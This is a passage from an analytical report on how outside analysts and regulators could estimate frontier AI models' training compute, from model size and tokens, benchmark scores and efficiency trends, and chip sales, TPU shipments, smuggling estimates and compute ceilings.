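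Synthetic data causes a further problem, because a count of training tokens leaves out the compute used to generate them. If the model that writes the text has ten times as many active parameters as the model trained on it, generating each token takes more than three times as much compute as training on it. An outsider can't see how much of the text was synthetic, how much the developer discarded, or how many attempts the model made during reinforcement learning.

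### Combining the two errors

An estimate of compute multiplies active parameters by tokens, so it inherits the errors in both. Suppose active parameters are uncertain by a factor of 2 and tokens by a factor of 3. The worst case is a factor of 6, but it is unlikely that both errors will be large and in the same direction. If they are independent and log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the combined factor is:

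exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)²)) ≈ 3.7

Better measurements of size would help only a little. Even if the analyst knew the number of active parameters exactly, the error in the compute estimate would still be a factor of 3.

The errors in the parameter and token estimates are not independent if the analyst calculates the tokens from the parameters. Overestimating the parameters by a factor of 2 also doubles the token estimate, which makes the compute estimate four times too high. If the assumed ratio of tokens to parameters is itself uncertain by a factor of 3, the combined error is a factor of 5.9, compared with 3.7 if the errors were independent.

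An uncertainty factor of 2 for active parameters is also optimistic for a recent closed model. Li's revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion total parameters. Dividing by 13 gives about 360 billion active parameters, uncertain by a factor of 4. With 25 trillion training tokens, uncertain by a factor of 3, pretraining would have taken 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a combined uncertainty of almost a factor of 6. The range runs from about 9 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes both the European and the Californian threshold. Sturb and LawrenceC's estimate of 1.5 trillion total parameters would lower the central estimate to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

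### If the developer does not release the model

All these methods need a model to query, or at least a published price. If a developer uses a model only internally, outsiders have neither. They may be able to query a smaller model distilled from it, but that model's answers and speed reflect its own size, not the larger model's. Erdil thought GPT-4o was probably distilled from a larger model.

Li found a way to tell whether two models are related. Versions of a model that have the same parameters give the same wrong answer to 30–55% of the obscure questions they both get wrong, while independently trained models almost never do. This could help an investigator avoid counting one pretraining run twice when a developer sells the result under two names. But it requires answers from both models, so it can't reveal a parent model that the developer never released.

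A regulator with the power to demand access could run the memory tests on an unreleased model if it knew the model existed. Without access, outsiders must rely on disclosures by the developer or its staff and on evidence of the chips and electricity used in training.

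## Can training compute be read back from how well a model performs?

The number of training tokens is hard to infer, but an analyst can try to estimate training compute without it by testing the model's performance, which anyone with an account can do. More parameters and more training data both improve a model, so its performance should reflect its total training compute. Epoch AI uses this method when it knows little about a model's design or hardware. The method's main weakness is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute.

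### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for how much a model improves as training compute increases. The usual measure of improvement is pretraining loss, the average error when a model predicts text it did not train on. Loss can be measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of the original text when a program compresses it using the model's predictions. The better the model predicts the text, the fewer bits it takes to store.

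A recent example with numbers comes from Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a report by a company that aims to build coding agents. On private code, its training runs of roughly 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP reached losses of 0.246, 0.222 and 0.202 bits per byte. The second tenfold increase helped slightly less than the first. Researchers describe this pattern with a formula such as:

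loss ≈ E + A ÷ compute^α

E is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used, since no model can predict text perfectly. The developer fits the constants A and α to its own runs.

Developers use the curve to forecast how well a planned model will perform. An analyst can use it in reverse to estimate compute from a known loss. If Magic trained another model in the same way and its loss was 0.212, halfway between the losses of the last two runs, the training would have taken about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

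### From benchmark scores to compute

Outsiders usually can't measure a closed model's pretraining loss. They would need the probability the model gives to each token, which many services hide, and they would need the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Epoch therefore uses benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models. Epoch AI describes the procedure roughly as follows:

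1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models with known training compute, such as Meta's Llama 3.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of compute.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the closed model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Repeat the calculation with some of the scores left out, to check that the result stays reasonable.
5. Combine the result with anything else known about the developer's computing resources.

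The curves are S-shaped because a score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Take a benchmark on which models trained with 10^25 FLOP score 50%, and let the curve be:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × (log₁₀ compute − 25)))

A score of 50%, give or take two points, corresponds to between 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A score of 97% with the same margin corresponds to between 3 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A benchmark therefore gives little information about the compute of the best models if they have nearly solved it or if they all fail it. Scores also scatter around the curve, more on some benchmarks than on others. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows how to combine this scatter with a benchmark's difficulty and slope to calculate how precisely one score measures a model's capability. Using many benchmarks reduces the scatter.

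Leaving out some of the scores tests whether the benchmarks give consistent estimates, but it can't reveal an error they all share. If a closed developer needs half as much compute as the developers of the reference models to reach the same performance, the estimate from every benchmark will be about twice the true figure. Epoch tries to limit this error by choosing reference models with similar algorithmic efficiency. For the leading models of 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But choosing them well already requires some idea of how efficient the closed developer is.

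One explanation for a difference between open and closed models, given in a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, is that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. The curves relating performance to compute therefore rest largely on open models, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, open models score higher than their compute alone would justify, and a curve fitted to them will underestimate the compute of closed models. Better methods at the closed developers have the opposite effect, making the curve overestimate their compute.

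### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks go out of date quickly, and two models often have few benchmarks in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, puts them all on one scale. The statistical model behind it comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

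A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula matches the actual scores as closely as possible. If some models have results on both an old test and a new one, the program can estimate how much harder the new one is. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four scores for each model and corrects for random guessing on multiple-choice tests.

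Epoch's index uses arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch doesn't use training compute to calculate the index, so an analyst can compare index scores with compute estimates without circular reasoning, as long as the estimates didn't come from benchmark scores.

The index has its own measurement error. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Alexander Barry built a Bayesian version of the index, which gives a distribution of plausible values for each capability instead of a single estimate. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends this approach to separate scores for areas such as agentic capabilities and fluid intelligence. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, with a shift of a few months to years in the estimated dates when models overtake various groups of people. An interval from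 a single run can therefore be too narrow. Even a correct interval covers only the uncertainty in a model's capability, not the uncertainty in how much compute its developer needed to reach that capability.

### Why scores can't separate compute from efficiency

To connect capability with compute, Ho and colleagues use a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. Estimates of k from three generations of Meta's Llama models average 0.168. With that value, ten times the compute adds 0.39 to a model's capability on the paper's scale, or roughly 10 points on the ECI. At that rate, the interval for o3 corresponds to an error of only about a factor of 1.5 in compute.

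The larger error comes from b. Writing the methods as an efficiency multiplier, equal to e^(b ÷ k), gives:

capability = k × ln(compute × efficiency)

A developer that halves its training compute and doubles its efficiency gets an equally capable model. An outside observer can therefore estimate only the product of compute and efficiency from a benchmark score, and testing the model on more benchmarks doesn't separate the two.

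*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and finds that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it. The company knows its own compute, so it concludes that its methods have become about three times as efficient. An outsider who has the same curve of performance against compute for the 2025 methods, but doesn't know how much compute the company used, would conclude that it used 10^26 FLOP.

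Correcting for this requires an estimate of how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates vary widely. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 a year among the leading models and by a factor of 9 among the most efficient ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an older estimate of 2 to 6. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3,360 times over roughly a decade, where earlier work had found 22,000. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models, which would multiply to about 44-fold.

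| Source | Basis of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6× (range 1–50×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmarks, most efficient models | 9× (range 3–40×) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A 2024 study | 2–6× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining, about a decade | About 2.3× |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | About 1.9× |

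The lower figures probably understate the gain at the frontier, because they cover only pretraining and because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that a decade of progress could amount to only a factor of 20 at 10^16 FLOP. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies. The high end of the range from Ho and colleagues is also somewhat suspect, because it depends on the Llama 3.1 models, for which k was unusually low for reasons Ho and colleagues can't explain.

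Consider a developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and is one year ahead of the reference models in its methods. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that a year of progress raises b by 0.297, so the analyst's figure will be too high by:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9

If a developer one year ahead used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate would be 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. This would cause a false alarm if the developer had truthfully declared that it was below California's threshold. With a yearly gain of 2, the estimate would be 10^26, and with a gain of 50 it would be 2.5 × 10^27. The estimate can also be too low, since a developer one year behind could use 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP and appear to have used only 5 × 10^25.

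An analyst who knew the developer was a year ahead could divide the compute estimate by the yearly gain in training efficiency. If that gain is between 2 and 10, dividing by 4.5 leaves an error of at most a factor of about 2.2, which would be good for an outside estimate. But developers keep their methods secret, and high scores don't prove a lead because more compute would also produce them.

A developer's measured efficiency also varies with the test text and the comparison model. On private code, Magic's roughly 10^23 FLOP run matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about one forty-eighth of the compute. On mathematical reasoning, its advantage over that model was a factor of 127. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the advantage was a factor of 47 on code and 15 on mathematics. An analyst who judged Magic's compute by DeepSeek's or Nvidia's curve would therefore overestimate it by a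 factor of 15 to 127. Magic may be an extreme case, but a secretive developer could be one too.

### Reinforcement learning and the GPT-5 case

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores with much less compute than pretraining, at least while a developer still does little of it. OpenAI had found that it could improve models quickly by expanding the later stages of training. Expanding them on a model as large as GPT-4.5, or starting an even larger pretraining run, would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments. In Epoch's view, OpenAI therefore worked from a smaller model and had GPT-5 ready by August 2025. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because the later stages could not keep growing quickly and remain a small part of the total.

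Benchmark inversion implies that GPT-5 used more training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas Epoch claims it used less. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4.5's capability at 2.09 and GPT-5's at 2.65. If OpenAI's methods had not changed, GPT-5 would have needed e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168), or about 28 times, as much compute. The values of k from the separate Llama generations give factors from 16 to over 100. Epoch's claim is also an outside estimate, but it would have to be wrong by more than a factor of 28 for the 28-fold estimate to be right.

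The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 confirm that scores can rise a great deal without better pretraining. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists these values:

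| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Claude's loss of 0.279 is not comparable with GPT-4o's 0.904 because the two companies measured their losses separately. Anthropic's index is its own version of the ECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the group's tools, Anthropic's version includes hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. But the two scales seem close enough for a rough calculation, since o3 scores 149 on one and 147 on the other.

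The three Claude models had nearly equal losses, which suggests that they were about equally well pretrained and may have shared the same pretrained model. At 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, an analyst would still assign Claude 3.7 about 11 times the compute of Claude 3.5. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would imply a factor of more than 100. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Reinforcement learning adds to training compute, but it would have to use more than 100 times the compute of GPT-4o's entire training for the estimate to be correct.

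GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, consistent with a larger pretraining run, but its benchmark score was 12 points lower. Ranking the two models' training compute by benchmark score would probably put them in the wrong order.

An analyst could try to correct for reinforcement learning by adjusting for a model's release date. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed pretraining loss (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0) across 19 open reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, a compute estimate based on the ECI would rise about fivefold each year even if pretraining did not improve.

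One correction won't suit every developer, though. In the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist writes that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A curve that included OpenAI's early reasoning models would therefore have underestimated the compute of Anthropic's models from the same period. The suggested explanation, that Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning later, is plausible but unconfirmed.

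### Distillation and thinking time

Distillation also makes a model better than its own training compute would suggest, because the model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their analysis for this reason. GPT-4o may be an example. Its capability score of 1.77, against 1.60 for the original GPT-4, implies about 2.8 times the compute at unchanged efficiency. If GPT-4o had an eighth of GPT-4's parameters, as Erdil estimated, and both models used the same share of them for each token, GPT-4o would have needed about 22 times as many training tokens to reach that much compute. Distillation, which Erdil suspected, or other improvements in method seem more likely to explain its score. When an analyst overestimates a distilled model's training compute, part of the excess reflects the compute used to train its teacher, which the Commission's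 rules don't require the developer to count.

Thinking time also makes it harder to infer training compute from performance. A reasoning model can write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which uses compute after training has ended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this as a separate source of capability. Epoch takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across thinking settings, so the index partly reflects how long the developer lets the model think. Turning thinking off, where the service allows it, would make the comparison fairer, but it wouldn't remove the effect of reinforcement learning, which has already changed the model's parameters.

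### Whether pretraining loss would be a better guide

Pretraining loss avoids several of these problems because developers measure it before reinforcement learning and it doesn't depend on thinking time. Pachocki argues for using it to compare developers, and an analyst who had it could at least separate the effects of pretraining and later training. But loss still reflects both compute and efficiency. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks better algorithms are now the main cause of rising capability, which makes total compute a much poorer guide to capability than loss. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP would fit that view.

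OpenAI's curve shows that explaining loss by compute alone would be misleading. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses on code from its own codebase. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. If compute had caused the whole earlier decline, and methods had stayed the same, a sevenfold acceleration would require compute to grow by 5^7, or about 78,000 times, a year. OpenAI may have moved to much larger runs in 2026, but it can't have grown them that fast, so better methods or better data must explain a large part of the change.

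A critic suggested that the code itself was the reason, since recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov's results make this less likely as a general explanation, because the open models' losses on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated. The results don't rule it out for OpenAI's own codebase.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. Kaplan's examples, according to 机器之心, include changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) falls at the end of training, and adding other training goals. Either could make the loss look worse without harming the finished model, and customers wouldn't notice. A developer that wanted to hide a large training run could therefore report a misleadingly high loss with almost no downside. To make benchmark scores misleadingly low, it would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results, which outsiders can check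 by testing the model.

### Comparing models with similar methods

Despite these errors, performance is still evidence of training compute, because compute varies far more than efficiency over the whole range of models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently, a 26-fold difference. But a model at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. If benchmark scores imply a thousandfold difference in compute between two models, the higher-scoring one very probably used more. The 28-fold difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 was too small to support the same conclusion. Most comparisons that matter to a regulator are between leading models, where the differences in compute are smaller and developers' secret methods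 matter most.

The method works best within one family of models. Ho and colleagues could estimate k only from families that shared training methods, because otherwise they could not attribute a rise in capability to compute. An analyst who knew the compute of one model in a family could estimate that of its siblings fairly well, provided the developer had not distilled them or given some of them much more reinforcement learning. Across developers, the range depends on how closely the analyst can match their methods. With a sixfold yearly gain, the error is about a factor of 6 if the analyst does not know whether a developer is a year ahead or a year behind. If the uncertainty is six months, the factor falls to 2.4, or about 2.7 after including the error in the index. The exact value of k also matters less when the reference model has a similar score, but it is difficult to find such a model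 whose compute is known.

An estimate from performance can also supplement one from parameters and tokens. For a recent closed model, each method has an error of roughly a factor of 6. If the errors were independent, averaging the two estimates on a logarithmic scale would reduce the error to about a factor of 3.5. In practice, the errors are likely to be correlated. For example, a developer that learns to use a smaller share of a model's parameters for each token can get the same performance from less compute, which makes the estimate from performance too high. An analyst who still assumes the old ratio of total to active parameters will overestimate the active parameters, so both estimates will be too high.

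## What do chip sales and shipments show?

Analysts can also start from the hardware, since training a model requires chips. A few companies design nearly all the chips used for large training runs, and most of them publish their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI uses these accounts to estimate how many chips exist, who owns them and where they are. These estimates put an upper limit on the compute a developer could have used, though they don't give the training compute of a particular model.

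### From revenue to chips

The basic calculation is:

chips sold ≈ revenue × share of revenue from that chip ÷ average price

Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from AI chips and servers separately from its networking revenue. Chips and servers brought in $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of this revenue came from hardware, divides it among chip models using executives' comments to investors, and takes prices from press and analyst reports. If hardware made up 97%, and the H100 and the closely related H200 brought in 80% of that at an average price of $28,200, Nvidia would have sold about 2.8 million of them that year. With Epoch's 2024 price range of $25,000 to $32,000, the estimate is 2.5 to 3.2 million.

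Nvidia later released figures that can be used to check Epoch's model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100 generation and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The close match for the H100 generation is only weak evidence that the model is accurate, because Epoch had raised its price assumptions partly to fit Huang's number. When Epoch fixed a bug that had inflated prices, its count rose above Nvidia's figure, so it adjusted the prices again, which brought the count almost back to its earlier value. The Blackwell count, which is 15% too low, is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy. If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the two errors partly cancel, and Epoch's estimate of total computing capacity is only about 7% too low.

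Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, based on their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and an older A100 counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents. The conversion doesn't account for memory or the connections between chips, so two fleets with the same total can differ in how well they train a model.

### Google's TPUs in 2026

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom, which completes the design and arranges manufacture. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Venkat Somala and Josh You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in early August. That was 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined capacity grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are more powerful.

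Neither company publishes the number of TPUs, so Epoch's method for estimating it has more steps than the one for Nvidia:

1. Take Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking, and keep the share from custom chips, which Broadcom has put at 65–70%.
2. Subtract what other customers paid. For 2024 this was fairly easy, because Meta had reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom.
3. Estimate what each TPU version costs to make, from the prices of silicon, memory, packaging and assembly.
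4. Add Broadcom's profit margin to get the price.
5. Divide the revenue among TPU versions, and divide each part by its price.

For the version called v7, Epoch estimates a manufacturing cost of $4,600 to $5,500 and a price of $9,800 to $14,700, with a median of $12,000. An illustration with round numbers shows how much each input matters. Suppose Broadcom took in $12 billion from custom chips in a quarter, 80% of it was for TPUs, and all of them were v7s, each worth about 2.3 H100s. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

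| Assumption | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 800,000 | 1.9 million |
| Price of $9,800 | 980,000 | 2.3 million |
| Price of $14,700 | 650,000 | 1.5 million |
| TPUs are 70% of custom-chip revenue | 700,000 | 1.6 million |
| TPUs are 90% of custom-chip revenue | 900,000 | 2.1 million |
| A fifth of TPU spending goes on the cheaper v6e | 1.1 million | 1.9 million |

The number of chips depends heavily on the mix of versions, and Epoch has little information about that mix beyond conversations with experts. The mix hardly affects total capacity here, because the v6e costs about a third as much as the v7 and is a bit more than a third as fast. For capacity, price is the most uncertain input, mainly because of Broadcom's margin. A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a 50% margin and $14,300 at 65%, the two ends of Epoch's range. Together, the uncertainties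 in price and revenue shares give an error of about a factor of 1.3, much smaller than the errors from inferring a model's size or judging its performance.

Broadcom's revenue split may get harder to estimate, because an analyst can no longer subtract one disclosed customer's revenue and assign the rest to Google. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began shipping the newer TPU 8i and OpenAI's first custom chip in the same quarter. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom is also increasing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of Meta's chips.

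### Production capacity and Chinese chips

Estimates of chip shipments based on revenue can be checked against manufacturing data. Epoch AI estimates how much each large chip designer uses of three scarce inputs: advanced silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging that joins memory to processor. A designer can't ship more chips than its share of the packaging allows.

Supply-chain evidence gave a close estimate for Trainium2, a chip Amazon designs for its own data centres. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of them, using satellite images of two large sites, company statements and guesses about what share of the chips those sites held. A month later Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million, so Epoch's estimate was 1.8 times the disclosed number. Morgan Stanley had forecast a year earlier, from packaging allocations, that 1.1 million would be made in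 2025. Adding production in 2024, which the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated at about a quarter of that, gives a total of 1.4 million.

Chinese production is harder to count. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, publishes the number of chips it sells, and Epoch estimates that its 2025 sales included about 110,000 of its main AI chip, or roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents. For Huawei, which is much larger, Epoch relies on outside analysts and estimates 2025 output at 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range looks too narrow because it excludes two of the available estimates. The brokerage Bernstein expected Huawei to make 350,000 of each of its two main chips, which comes to about 390,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch's conversion rates, and the US Commerce Department put the total at only 200,000 chips. Epoch had reasons to prefer SemiAnalysis's more detailed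 figures, but its range leaves little room for them to be wrong. Even if the count is right, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* warns that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect their real performance.

Epoch leaves out chips designed by Microsoft, Meta, Intel, and start-ups such as Cerebras. It thinks these chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity.

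### From chips to owners and users

Estimating each company's share of the chips adds error to that already in the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates these shares from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It attributes ownership informally, without strict legal criteria.

Ownership is also a poor guide to chip use, because most frontier developers rent at least some of their chips from cloud companies. Epoch guesses that Anthropic uses 60–90% of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Out of a total of 1.4 million chips, or about 930,000 H100-equivalents, that share would be 560,000 to 840,000 H100-equivalents that Anthropic uses but Amazon owns. In September 2026 Epoch began estimating use separately for five leading developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), but those figures combine research, training and running models for customers.

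A chip that has been sold may not be running. Epoch counts chips when the designer delivers them, and they may sit in a warehouse until a building has power. Amazon's 1.4 million chips had "landed", which could mean installed or merely delivered. Epoch also thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years, so a running total of sales since 2022 includes more and more retired chips over time.

Epoch combines customs records with data on domestic production to find out which countries the chips went to. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which catalogued individual machines, found 75% and 15%. The two estimates for the United States are close. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also notes that customers can rent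 machines from abroad, so a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it.

Customs records measure AI chip shipments only roughly. According to World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*, the product codes in its trade data cover all chips, computers and parts, and the totals don't subtract goods that a country imports and then re-exports. An analyst can pick out AI servers by price, because they cost far more than ordinary ones, but only if the trader declared them honestly.

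### The Malaysian gap

Customs data can still help detect chip shipments when two countries record the same trade differently. In the fifteen months to June 2025, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The servers cost between $80,000 and $150,000 each, which suggests that they contained AI chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* bases the estimate in its title on the $3.2 billion difference.

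Smuggled chips could plausibly appear in China's import records but not in Malaysia's export records. Selling them is legal inside China, so importers have little reason to deceive Chinese customs, whereas the exporter may be breaking American or Malaysian rules. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says that the gap doesn't prove diversion. It could also arise innocently, because importing countries usually record where goods were made, and exporting countries where they are going next. If a Malaysian factory sold servers to China through Hong Kong, China could record them as Malaysian while Malaysia recorded an export to Hong Kong.

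The computing capacity represented by the dollar figure is also uncertain. At the recorded prices, $3.2 billion would buy between 21,000 and 40,000 servers. If the servers held H100s, at a typical price of about $35,000 per chip including the server, the shipments would amount to about 90,000 H100-equivalents. If the servers held the same mix of H100s and Blackwells as in the largest American smuggling case, the total would be about 180,000.

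Malaysian customs has caught some shipments with false declarations. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that in June 2026 customs officers seized 72 servers at the airport that were labelled "computer components". Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another shipment, declared as electric components. Together, the two seizures are worth less than 1% of the gap in the trade data. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that in November the United States issued rules requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Licences would give the American government a better record of who is buying, but the public might not see it.

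### How many chips were smuggled in total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's.

Epoch reached this figure in two ways. One starts from known cases of diversion, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them from two cases. In the first case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. The second involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could later locate about 86,000. Epoch allows that none of the missing chips may have gone to China. It then scales this total up to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000.

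The estimate of smuggled chips depends most on the detection rate. Epoch's median for that rate is about 25%, which multiplies the known cases by four. A rate of 10% would multiply them by ten, and a rate of 80% by 1.25. Epoch based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it is hard to know whether chip smuggling resembles either.

The other method multiplies the number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It also allowed for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This method gives a median of 700,000.

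The two medians are close, which is reassuring, but the methods aren't fully independent because both depend on investigative journalism and several cases appear in both sets of evidence. Averaging the results therefore probably made the final range somewhat too narrow. Earlier estimates used some of the same material. One, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, was 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million.

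The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. When Epoch published it in April 2026, American rules generally allowed such rentals, so a Chinese developer could have trained a large model without bringing any chips into China.

### Holdings as a ceiling

If an analyst knows how many chips a developer could use, the chip-time formula gives an upper limit on its training compute:

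ceiling ≈ chips available × time × peak speed × highest plausible utilisation

A developer with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in three months if the chips ran at 50% of their 8-bit peak, which would be exceptionally good. A declaration that the developer stayed below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be believable without any knowledge of the model. But if the training might have lasted four months, the ceiling would rise to just above 10^26 FLOP.

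The ceiling is valid only if the count includes every chip the developer could have used, so the analyst should take the top of the range for the developer's own chips and add rented and smuggled ones. Missing a single large rental contract would make the ceiling too low. A ceiling can show that a developer was unable to cross a threshold, but not that a developer with enough chips crossed it. A high ceiling is therefore little help to an investigator who suspects that a declaration is too low.

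Most leading developers now have enough chips that the upper limit on their training compute is very high. Performing 10^26 FLOP in three months takes about 32,000 H100-equivalents at 20% of 8-bit peak, slightly better than DeepSeek achieved with V3. Nvidia sold about 215,000 A100s and 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. That is about 74,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two such training runs worldwide. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026 would be enough for about 60.

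The ceiling on training compute rises with the stock of chips, while the legal thresholds stay fixed. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth in new sales has slowed, but Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), still put it at 2.5-fold a year. Epoch estimates that Elon Musk's xAI had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running at 20% of peak, those chips could perform 2 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, twenty times California's threshold.

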